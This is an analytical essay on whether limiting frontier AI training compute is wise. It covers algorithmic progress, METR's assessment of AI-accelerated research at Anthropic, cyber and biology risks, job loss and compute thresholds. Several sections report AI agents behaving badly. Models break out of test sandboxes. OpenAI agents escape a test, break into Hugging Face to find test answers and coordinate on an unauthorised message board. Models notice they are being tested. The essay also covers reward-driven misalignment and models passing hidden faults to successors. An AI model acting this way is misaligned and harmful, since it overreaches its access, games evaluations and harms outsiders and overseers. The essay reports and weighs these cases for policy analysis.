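*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate how quickly better methods had reduced the compute needed for a given performance. Its estimate implies a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency over that period. Even so, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* reports that more compute and data accounted for 60 to 95 per cent of the improvement in performance, and new algorithms for the rest. The distinction between better methods and more compute is less clear than these estimates suggest.

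*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* investigates which individual methods produced the 22,000-fold gain. The researchers removed one component of a model at a time (ablation) and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss. Most components saved less than half the compute. All of them together, including the change from an older design, made training 7.9 times as efficient in the small models tested. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so their effects partly overlapped. Adding published estimates for methods the researchers did not test, such as mixture of experts and better data, brought the total to about 76-fold, which is some 290 times smaller than the gain they were trying to explain.

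The researchers looked for the missing gain by training models of different sizes. The older LSTM design reads text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. The Transformer, which replaced it after 2017 and underlies today's language models, uses attention instead. In the smallest comparison, the Transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach the same loss. To reach a lower loss, which required larger runs, it needed only one twenty-ninth. The researchers extrapolated this trend to the compute used to train a notable model in 2023 and estimated that switching to the Transformer reduced the compute needed at that scale by a factor of 352.

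A second method also became more valuable with size. Kaplan and colleagues had advised developers in 2020 to spend most of any extra compute on more parameters. In 2022, researchers at Google DeepMind showed with a model called Chinchilla that parameters and training text should grow at about the same rate. Following the wrong advice cost little in small runs, which may be why nobody corrected it sooner, as *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests. By 2023, the correction was worth a factor of about 3.7. The remaining methods, whose value did not change with size, added a factor of 2.6:

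352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

The study's exact figure is 3,360, which differs from the original estimate by a factor of about 6.5. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the two methods that depend on size account for 88 per cent of the total.

We cannot say exactly how much of the progress came from ideas and how much from compute. The Transformer's gain over the LSTM was a factor of 8 in a very small run and 352 in a large one. Without scaling up, developers would have gotten only a small part of the Transformer's benefit, and much of the extra compute would have been wasted if they had kept using the LSTM. The additional factor of 44 required both the Transformer and the larger scale, so the share credited to each depends on the accounting method chosen.

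This also affects the results of Mertens and colleagues. They assume that a better method has the same proportional effect on a small run as on a large one. As a check, they let the effect of compute differ between periods, and it rose from 0.64 at the start to 0.80 at the end. This fits with newer methods helping more in larger runs, but the estimates were too uncertain to rule out chance. Part of what they attribute to compute may therefore come from methods that needed compute to work.

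The 3,360-fold figure is uncertain too. The largest Transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Llama 2 70B has over 2,000 times as many. Extrapolating that far can turn a small error in the trend into a large one. Still, the two methods accounted for most of the gain even when the researchers changed the estimated difference between the designs by a quarter. The study covers methods only up to 2023, before the growth of reinforcement learning, and includes no experiments on training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* argues that better data may account for most of what researchers call algorithmic progress, and that some estimates could change nearly tenfold under different statistical assumptions.

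If the findings hold for newer methods, a limit on compute would not only deny developers the extra compute but also reduce what they gain from each new idea. They might also miss ideas that look useless in small experiments. Better data, or a new design that helps equally at every size, could be an exception, because developers under a limit could still get their full benefit.

### Whether smaller developers catch up

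Diminishing returns could eventually make additional compute hardly worth buying. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that "meek" models, trained on a limited budget, will approach the performance of the best. They imagine one developer whose budget for training stays the same and another whose budget grows exponentially. Both benefit from cheaper chips and better methods, so the first developer's models also improve. The difference in loss between them after t years is:

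gap = A(SᵗC₀)^(−α) − A(GᵗSᵗC₀)^(−α)

C₀ is the compute both developers start with, S is the yearly improvement they share, and G is the yearly growth in the richer developer's budget. A and α are constants of the scaling law. Both terms shrink towards zero, so the gap first widens and then closes, even though the difference in compute grows without limit.

*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) generalised this argument and found that the conclusion depends on the measure of performance. The paper calls a measure "meek" if the performance gap between any two exponentially growing amounts of compute eventually disappears, and "mighty" if it does not. Every measure with an upper limit, such as a test score or win rate, is meek. A measure that has no upper limit and grows smoothly is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of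 compute. Squaring the compute, for example from 10¹² to 10²⁴ FLOP, raises log log C by only a small fixed amount. Very few useful measures without a limit grow that slowly.

The same two models can therefore look increasingly similar on one measure and increasingly different on another. Suppose each developer's model makes an error on 1 per cent of the steps in a job, and that errors fall in proportion to the loss. Suppose also that shared progress makes each dollar of compute four times as effective every year, and that the richer developer triples its budget every year. These rates are only illustrative. With the Chinchilla scaling law, under which halving the error takes about 90 times the compute, the results are:

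| Years | Success on a 100-step job, fixed budget | Success on a 100-step job, growing budget | Longest job done half the time, fixed budget | Longest job done half the time, growing budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 37% | 69 steps | 69 steps |
| 5 | 71% | 86% | 200 steps | 470 steps |
| 10 | 89% | 98% | 590 steps | 3,200 steps |
| 20 | 99% | almost 100% | 5,000 steps | 146,000 steps |

A customer with 100-step jobs would notice a large difference after five years and hardly any after twenty, but a customer who wants AI to carry out ever longer projects would see the richer developer's lead grow throughout. Fogelson and colleagues use chess as a real example. The best engines may keep improving for a long time, but a cheap phone can already beat any human player, so someone who only wants to beat people gains nothing from a stronger engine.

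The argument is about the long run, so the gap may still be wide for decades. It also assumes that better methods spread to everyone. Mertens and colleagues found that companies keep a good part of their techniques private, which would delay the poorer developer. Thompson co-wrote both papers on meek models, the studies by Mertens and by Ho, and the study of the Transformer's advantage, so these results do not come from independent groups.

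The comparison with a limit on training compute is also imperfect. A developer with a fixed budget can buy more operations each year as chips get cheaper, while one under a cap measured in FLOP has to rely on better methods alone. Some methods show their value only in very large runs, and fewer of these might reach everyone else if the cap also applied to the richest developers.

Some researchers expect the next large advance to come from a new idea instead of a larger budget. Yann LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found a company that builds models of the physical world, which LeCun considers more promising than larger language models. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has argued that the field is returning from an age of scaling to an age of research. The Transformer gives them some support, since that one design change was worth more than all the smaller improvements combined. But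 the Transformer became most valuable when companies trained it with enormous compute, and a successor might create the same demand for compute.

### Compute and economic value

Test scores and the length of a job don't measure what AI is worth to its users. Fogelson and colleagues consider revenue an especially important measure, because companies can keep increasing their training compute only if customers pay for the result. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at a rate of about eightfold a year in early 2026.

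Revenue is only indirect evidence that larger training runs create value. It can rise without a better model, when more people use the existing one, and price competition can keep it well below the value customers get. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, although both companies had models near the frontier, so something besides capability must have affected their growth.

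American workers did not report saving more time per hour of AI use as models improved. The capability of older models may already be enough for many office tasks, in which case a cheaper model adds more value than a better one. Lower prices would also let companies profitably automate more than the 23 per cent of exposed work that Acemoglu assumed, even if frontier models did not improve.

For long jobs, better models can be much more useful than their test scores indicate. If an agent gets 99 per cent of steps right, halving its error rate raises its chance of completing a 20-step job without a mistake from 82 to 90 per cent, and a 200-step job from 13 to 37 per cent. Halving errors through pretraining alone would take about 90 times the compute. A good automatic checker might achieve it with much less, but only in fields where one exists.

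The argument's second premise, that most of the gains need no larger training runs, is therefore most plausible for short tasks with a fixed standard, such as answering routine customer questions. It is least plausible for long projects and scientific research, where a better model can do work that a weaker one cannot finish at any price.

### How far AI speeds up research at Anthropic

AI systems that do research could weaken the link between compute and progress by finding better methods faster. METR examined this in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR staff spent 11 weeks reviewing Anthropic's internal data, including unreleased models' scores, and held about 15 interviews.

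METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is an index of many test scores that has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to the use of AI but called this estimate very uncertain, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

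METR found that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster, but its ordinary growth may still have contributed a great deal, so the finding does not show that Anthropic could have made the same progress with a fixed amount of compute. If ordinary growth did contribute that much, progress from other sources must have accelerated by much more than a factor of two. If half of the earlier progress came from growing compute, progress from other sources had to triple for the total to double. If compute had accounted for 80 per cent, as in the lowest estimate by Mertens and colleagues for the frontier, progress from other sources had to increase sixfold.

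METR had thought a marked acceleration unlikely because of diminishing returns and the field's dependence on compute. Its finding suggests that the balance between compute and methods has changed since early 2025, or that the index exaggerates the acceleration. Most tasks in the index have answers that are easy to check, and reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. METR notes that Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. It also gives reasons its estimate could be too low, including signs that some growth rates have risen further.

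Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that an exact account of the causes would help others go faster. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions. METR also found that Anthropic's public risk report from August had understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

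AI still helps mostly by assisting human researchers. McCandlish pointed out that METR thinks AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). That extrapolation assumes AI research will keep accelerating, which depends partly on whether it runs short of compute.

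### Experiments as a bottleneck

An AI researcher can propose a hundred changes to a training method in an afternoon, but testing whether each one works requires chips. If the number of chips grows slowly, researchers may propose changes faster than a company can test them.

Kwa takes this into account when estimating the effect of AI on research at Anthropic. Because progress needs both labour and compute, he guesses that researchers would have to become about 3.5 times as productive for total progress to double. A simple formula for this relationship is:

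rate of progress = (research labour)^a × (research compute)^(1 − a)

With compute held fixed, Kwa's guess implies that a is about 0.55. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. If that were true, the formula would predict progress at about four times the old rate, twice what METR found. Either the staff overestimated their productivity, or research depends more on compute than Kwa assumed. METR considers an overestimate likely enough that it treats the polls as very weak evidence.

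More labour always helps under this formula, but experiments might impose a firmer limit. Suppose a research project takes five days of thinking and programming and five days of waiting for a training run. If AI reduces the thinking and programming to one day, the project takes six days instead of ten. Even if AI reduced that work to nothing, the project would still take five days, so progress could at most double. To go faster, researchers would have to run several projects at once, which takes more chips, or learn as much from smaller runs.

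AI could help with smaller runs by choosing experiments better, stopping failed ones early and making the training software more efficient. Small runs are enough to test methods that work equally well at every size, but they are less useful for methods like the Chinchilla correction, whose benefit barely shows until runs are large. A company that relied on many small experiments might therefore make quick, incremental progress but miss the changes that matter most at the frontier.

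There was also reason to expect a slowdown in 2026. Compute for reinforcement learning had been growing much faster than total compute, which was possible only while reinforcement learning used a small share of the total. *METR Time Horizons* includes a trend in which the length of tasks that AI can complete goes from doubling every three and a half months back to doubling every seven months by the end of 2026. METR's assessment of Anthropic is evidence against a slowdown, though it covers one company and uses a different measure.

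METR saw no evidence that a shortage of compute for training or experiments, data, or new algorithms would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident in this result, and its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic has far more chips than most research groups, so it may have avoided a shortage by buying enough of them, even if experiments need a lot of compute.

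The effect of a limit on training compute depends on which compute it covers. Denain and Wu found that final training runs use a minority of R&D compute. A cap on the size of each run would therefore leave most experiments legal and might free more chips for them. AI-assisted research could continue to improve reinforcement learning, training data and small models below the cap, and only tests that require larger runs would stop. A limit on all R&D compute would also restrict the experiments and would slow AI-assisted research much more, but regulators would have to monitor everything a company does with its chips besides serving customers.

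## Risks of further scaling and risks of wide use

Limits on training would deprive society of some future benefits. The case for accepting that loss depends on the third premise, that stronger models would add serious risks that existing ones do not. Researchers can measure part of this now by counting the software flaws that existing models find or testing whether a chatbot helps novices in a laboratory. But the worst feared harms would come from models that nobody has built yet.

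In *The Closing Window*, MIRI researcher Barnett (2026) calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it can cause catastrophic harm directly, or if it can substantially help to develop another model that could. The term also covers a harmless model that someone could modify to do either. Barnett does not think existing models meet this definition, and would let people keep using them while governments prohibited training above a set amount of compute.

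### From a larger training run to a catastrophe

People who worry about further scaling fear that it will produce dangerous abilities that developers did not predict. Developers can use scaling laws to forecast how well a model will predict text, but not whether it will be able to break into a computer. Long tasks make surprises more likely, because small gains in reliability at each step compound. If an attack has 100 steps and all of them must succeed, raising the success rate per step from 97 to 99 per cent raises the chance of completing it from about 5 to 37 per cent. A tester who had seen only the weaker agent might not have expected the stronger one to be capable of the attack.

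AI models' hacking ability has already grown faster than one company anticipated in its rules. In early 2026, Anthropic built a model that was a larger jump in capability than most of its earlier releases, and gave it only to partners who would use it for defence. According to hugobowne's summary of the model's system card (a developer's report on its tests), Anthropic restricted access because of the model's hacking skills, although its safety policy did not require this. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic says its analysis is limited by the possibility that capabilities change suddenly with scale.

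A capable model does more harm if it pursues goals its developers did not intend, a problem known as misalignment. Training rewards measurable results, such as passing a test, so a model can learn to get those results in ways its developers would have forbidden. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens of incidents in which agents clearly went against what their developers or users wanted, and that every major AI company had some.

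Stronger models do not always behave worse. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate the model from other systems. Most of the tasks could not be completed without breaking out of the sandbox. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent and Mythos 5.2, the most capable of them, in 3.1 per cent.

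Mythos 5.2 was more likely than earlier models to express suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in ordinary use harder to predict. The company rates the model's risk of misalignment as "low", up from "very low" for Claude Opus 5. Models have been observed breaking rules to finish tasks, but the risk that a model will pursue its own aims for a long time and hide them from its developers is still mostly a forecast.

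Many of the relevant dangers arise before a company releases a model to customers. Anthropic's staff had access to an early version of the restricted model from 24 February, after the company's first review ahead of internal use, a 24-hour check that the model would not damage internal systems. Agents inside a company may have access to its code, its chips and the training of their successors, and researchers sometimes switch off safeguards to see what a model can do. Anthropic considers catastrophic harm from misaligned models more likely in internal use than in outside use. A rule that applied only when a company released a model would not cover this earlier internal use.

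The last step is recursive self-improvement. METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, which suggests that this step has begun. The day after it released Mythos 5.2, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research, but it based this on the progress it expected from future models. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that the current model already meets the threshold. METR thinks it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 can fully automate research at Anthropic, so self-improvement without human involvement remains a forecast.

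Misalignment and self-improvement would make each other worse. If a model with a hidden fault does much of the work of training its successor, it may pass on the fault when fewer people are checking. David Krueger, an AI researcher who founded the non-profit Evitable, made this connection in an interview for Fortune. He considers it insane to hand control of the process to a system that is not clearly aligned (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

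### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when a group of agents left the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were looking for the answers to the test. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) reports that the agents ran on two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger one still in internal testing. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the test.

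METR later investigated and found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and files on an unauthorised message board. Hugging Face detected the intrusion, contained it and reported it to the police days before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

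The known damage was small. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models or datasets, although SecureWorld's *When AI Guardrails Cut Both Ways* points out that this finding is based on the company's own investigation. The agents had also obtained credentials for four accounts on four other services. OpenAI shut down the internal model, encrypted it and barred its researchers from using it.

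Amodei accepts that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal. But he fears that a similar, more capable group of agents with the same disregard for limits could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thinks this could happen within 6 to 12 months of his September essay.

The forecast assumes that abilities will grow faster than behaviour improves. Anthropic's sandbox results are some evidence against this, since the rate of rule-breaking fell by more than 90 per cent in three versions. But a low rate is less reassuring when there are many agents. If 1,000 agents each faced a situation like those in the test, a rate of 3.1 per cent would mean about 31 violations, and one might be enough to start an attack. This calculation illustrates the effect of large numbers and is not an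 estimate of how often violations will occur, because most real tasks offer far less reason to break out than Anthropic's scenarios did.

Others think the incident shows mainly that OpenAI was careless. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, objects to the idea of an AI "going rogue", because people decided to switch off the safeguards. In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out*, law professor Klonick (2026) argues that OpenAI described a badly built test environment as proof of how powerful its models were, so its apology also served as an advertisement. She thinks OpenAI's account leads legislators towards emergency shutdown powers when they should require incident reports, audits of test environments and compensation for outsiders who suffer harm. She also notes that most existing and proposed AI rules do not cover models that companies use internally.

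Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the AI industry, argues in *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace* that the agents were following instructions and trying to cheat on a test, without setting any larger goal of their own. He takes some comfort from this but expects more such incidents.

Comments by Colin Shea-Blymyer, a cybersecurity researcher at Georgetown University, support both readings. He first said the attack showed the highest level of autonomy anyone had seen from a language model in a hacking operation. After more details emerged about the four other accounts, he said that in several cases "the front door was left open", according to The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face*.

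Negligence let the agents get out, and their capabilities then enabled them to break into another company. A weak model in the same environment would probably have failed its test and done nothing else. If companies keep making ordinary mistakes, the harm from each mistake will depend on what their models can do, which supports the third premise even on Klonick's account. However, one of the two models was already on the market, so a training freeze that month would have left it in use. Better containment would have helped whether or not training continued.

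### Software flaws and the speed of repair

Existing models are already changing computer security. Organisations worldwide record newly published software flaws under a common numbering system called CVE. KIberblick's *100.000 CVEs* (2026) reports that the number for 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, as counted by the security company VulnCheck. It gives 48,150 for all of 2025, from a different count. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people searching for flaws with AI. Anthropic's programme accounted for only 442 of the 2026 flaws by 9 November, or about 0.5 per cent, so restricting one leading developer would hardly have changed the total.

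Attackers are exploiting more flaws than a year ago, but perhaps not in proportion to this growth. VulnCheck finds that they exploit a steady 1.4 per cent of flaws, which would mean that exploited flaws have doubled too. Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that Cisco Talos, a security research group, found a smaller rise. Published flaws rose 105 per cent in a year, but additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws rose only 37 per cent, which implies that the exploited share fell by a third. VulnCheck keeps its own, longer list, which may explain the difference.

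Exploitation has also become faster. The median time between the publication of a software flaw and its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. For about 23 per cent of exploited flaws, attacks began on or before the day of publication, before most users could protect themselves. VulnCheck's researcher Patrick Garrity still thinks AI has so far helped defenders more than attackers, partly because companies can find and repair flaws in their own software first.

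People have to fix the flaws that are reported, and a fix protects only the users who install it. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to the volunteers and companies that maintain 281 open-source projects, and knew of only 97 (6 per cent) that they had fixed, according to figures reproduced by Openwall (2026). Five months into the programme, VulnCheck counted 202 fixes. Some reports are wrong, and somebody has to check each one. In January, the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, stopped paying rewards for reports because AI-generated ones were overwhelming the team, as Clubic reports in *Deux fois plus de failles de sécurité recensées en 2026 qu’en 2025*.

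Companies can learn to repair security flaws faster. Customers of the security firm Synack took an average of 38 days to repair a flaw in 2025, down from 63 the year before, according to Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026). But these customers pay for security testing, and a volunteer who maintains a free program may have no comparable help.

A training freeze could give defenders a chance to catch up, though it would not remove any of these flaws or take existing models away from attackers. Talos expects the surge to level off once AI has worked through old code, but a better model can search the same code again and find more. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, found roughly twice as many flaws with Mythos 5.2 as with Mythos 5.1 in comparable searches, even though earlier searches had left fewer to find.

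Suppose a program has 600 flaws that today's models can find. Its maintainers repair 20 a month, and new code adds 5. If models stop improving, the backlog shrinks by 15 a month and disappears after 40 months. Now suppose a better model arrives every six months and reveals another 100 old flaws. The maintainers reduce the backlog by only 90 in that time, so it grows by 10 every six months and never disappears. If the new models also helped the maintainers write and check repairs, raising their pace to 25 a month, the backlog would shrink by 20 every six months and take 15 years to clear.

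The freeze would therefore help most where the main constraint is the number of people available to repair flaws. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams describes this situation in Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026). Attackers could still improve their results with more inference and better harnesses, as McFadyen and colleagues found in their hacking exercises, so the list of findable flaws would not stop growing altogether.

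### Attackers do not need the strongest models

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers malicious operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from one case of copying, none used its strongest models, Fable and Mythos. Criminals and spies instead used the weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models to attack many organisations at once. Anthropic says such campaigns would have required many skilled people a year earlier.

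A training freeze could do little about misuse that has already begun, as one case shows. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that a consultant in Mali used Claude to build a surveillance system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, but this didn't affect the finished system because it ran on other models installed on local machines.

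Anthropic selected these cases because they were notable, and it can find misuse only on its own services. Fable and Mythos might also be absent because they have stronger safeguards, a higher price or a shorter time on the market, so their absence doesn't show that criminals would gain nothing from them. But the cases do show that wide access to models well behind the frontier is enough for serious harm.

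### Biology

The evidence on biological weapons gives the third premise more support. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly assigned 153 beginners to two groups, one that could use only the internet and one that could also use the best models of mid-2025 without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. Over eight weeks, participants attempted tasks that together represent the work of producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

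Only 4 of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance. With so few successes, the trial could also have missed a moderate benefit. The researchers therefore combined the results of all the tasks in a further analysis, and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI got further in most of the procedures, even when they did not finish.

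AI helps much more with biology done on a computer. In a separate study, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices with AI answered biosecurity questions 4.16 times as accurately as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. Together, the two studies suggest that in mid-2025 a beginner's main obstacle was still practical skill, and no longer knowledge.

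The possible harm is so large that even a modest benefit to an attacker matters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports that forecasters predicted a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a future trial found that AI made novices five times as successful. The mid-2025 trial makes a benefit of that size unlikely for the models it tested, but those models are now well over a year old.

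Anthropic uses two thresholds for newer models. A model reaches the lower one if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts whose shortage limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had passed only the lower threshold, and reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.2. It also thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help "well-resourced threat actors".

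In one exercise, expert teams used Mythos 5.2 to work on difficult scientific problems. Graders estimated that reproducing the results without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Zvi Mowshowitz agrees that the model is probably below the higher threshold, but he doubts that tests like these would give advance warning of the model that crosses it.

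If Anthropic is right, a freeze now would stop its models just short of a serious new danger. The safety of existing models would still depend on filters, which customers dislike because they also block harmless questions. In August, Anthropic reduced the number of biology requests that Fable 5 blocked by about 85 per cent, while continuing to bar work such as virology (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*). Looser filters make the model more useful to researchers but may also let a dangerous request through, and a freeze on training would not prevent a company from loosening them too far.

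### Job loss

A training freeze would probably slow job losses but not prevent them, because existing models can displace workers as employers learn to use them. If employers cut jobs to match every extra hour saved in the earlier five-year projection, they would need about 1.3 per cent fewer workers under a freeze and 4.1 per cent fewer with better models. The actual cuts could be smaller, because cheaper services attract more customers. They could also be larger, because the projection leaves out work that agents do without a person, which is the kind most likely to replace an employee.

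The pace matters because people need time to retrain, move or find other work. Even if new jobs eventually replace the lost ones, a job that opens in ten years does not support a clerk who is laid off this year. In *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, Ojha lists the remedies Amodei proposes in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, including wage insurance, retraining and incentives for employers to keep staff. If demand for human labour fell permanently, Amodei would also consider higher taxes on AI-driven companies and a universal basic income. Governments could adopt any of these measures without limiting AI training, but a slower pace would give them more time to do so.

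### Whether wide use makes later limits harder

Encouraging people to use existing AI might undermine restrictions on compute for frontier training. Barnett argues that as businesses, armies and individuals come to depend on AI, the immediate harm from restricting it will grow and become more visible. Investors are already paying for data centres on the assumption that models will keep improving. AI companies also gain money and political influence from wide use, and he expects them to lobby against limits, perhaps with the help of persuasive AI systems. He thinks dependence is difficult to reverse, but that governments could still reduce the companies' influence.

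Dependence on existing models is a weaker obstacle to a training limit than dependence on further progress. A hospital that relies on a model to write its records would lose that model if the government banned inference, but not if it banned larger training runs. Barnett makes the same distinction and, for this reason, wants a restraint policy to preserve access to existing systems. But a company that has borrowed to build data centres for future models would lose from a training limit even if all its customers kept their current service.

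The companies' interests may not all favor the same policy. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI laboratories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a statement to ask the American government to help develop ways to slow AI progress. They did not ask any company to slow down yet, and supporting future tools is a smaller sacrifice for a company than giving up its next model. But the statement shows that an influential industry will not necessarily oppose every limit.

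The main reply to Barnett is that wide use also makes AI safer. Users reveal faults that developers' own tests missed, and revenue pays for the people who fix them. After disrupting each operation in its misuse report, Anthropic used what it had learned to strengthen its safeguards. Amodei calls current models "an almost endless gold mine" for learning how to build AI well, and thinks even one or two extra years of such work could greatly reduce the danger. His argument is a reason to study existing models for longer, and it fits a freeze at least as well as continued scaling.

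The argument about revenue is less convincing, because customers who pay for safeguards also pay for the next training run. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent more on compute for R&D than on inference in 2025. Use also reveals only some faults. Customers report wrong answers and blocked requests quickly, but they would be unlikely to notice a model that behaved well until it had an opportunity to cause serious harm. The attack on Hugging Face came out of an internal test rather than from customer use.

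Wide use helps most with frequent, visible faults. Barnett's objection is strongest when governments wait too long. If they prepare a limit while society depends only on existing models, they could let people keep those models. If they wait until a widely used model is dangerous, they will have to restrict something that millions of people need.

### A safe model that helps to build a dangerous one

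The hardest case for the policy is a released model that could not cause a catastrophe itself but is good at AI research. Customers could use it for years without serious harm, but someone else could use it to design better training methods and build a dangerous model sooner. The released model would already be catastrophically dangerous by Barnett's definition if it helped substantially.

If building the dangerous model would take four years with existing tools, and the released model doubles the speed of research, it would take two years instead. If the released model speeds up safety research equally, scientists can still do as much of that work before the dangerous model arrives. But legislatures, courts and regulators would have only half as long to prepare, since their work depends much less on the pace of research. Scientists would also finish less safety research in that time if the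 released model were better at raising test scores than at finding hidden faults, which are harder to measure.

Anthropic built safeguards into Fable 5 to block its use in developing rival frontier models, as Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Together with the filters for biology and hacking, these safeguards interrupted about 5 per cent of ordinary requests. Such filters can stop a direct request for research help, but rivals can also copy a model's abilities by training on its answers. Anthropic accuses one Chinese company, Moonshot AI, of doing this with Claude through more than 23 million exchanges between May and July.

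Filters offer even less protection once outsiders have a model's parameters, because they can run it on their own chips with the filters removed. Barnett estimates that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips, while running it takes only a few. Inspectors might find a training cluster but would be unlikely to find every small cluster that could run the model. A government also could not reliably undo the release, because nobody can prove that all copies of a model are gone.

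The danger of the released model therefore depends partly on who can act on its advice. If training the successor still takes a very large run and governments can prevent such runs, people may benefit from the released model for years at a tolerable risk. If better methods let developers train the successor with a small run, governments would also have to control use of the released model, and the policy of using existing AI while limiting training would no longer work.

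## Caps on training compute and how they lose force

No government has a law that forbids very large training runs. Such a law would set a compute cap, an amount of training compute that a developer may not exceed. Existing laws instead use compute thresholds. A developer that crosses a threshold may continue training but takes on legal duties, such as testing its model or reporting accidents.

### Laws that set thresholds

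The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The European Commission can also classify a model this way based on its capabilities (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). Developers must test such models for dangerous behaviour, protect them against cyberattacks and report serious incidents (Uuk, 2026, *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*).

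Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* points out that the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP covers the whole training process, so post-training can push a model over it. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining used just under 10²⁵ FLOP, and the model would reach the threshold if post-training added about 3 per cent.

President Biden's 2023 order on AI used a figure ten times higher, 10²⁶ FLOP. It also covered data centres capable of more than 10²⁰ FLOP/s, which a single cluster of Google's newest training chips now exceeds. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. According to Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, a newer Trump order sets up a voluntary scheme for frontier models but gives no compute figure, leaving that to the director of the National Security Agency.

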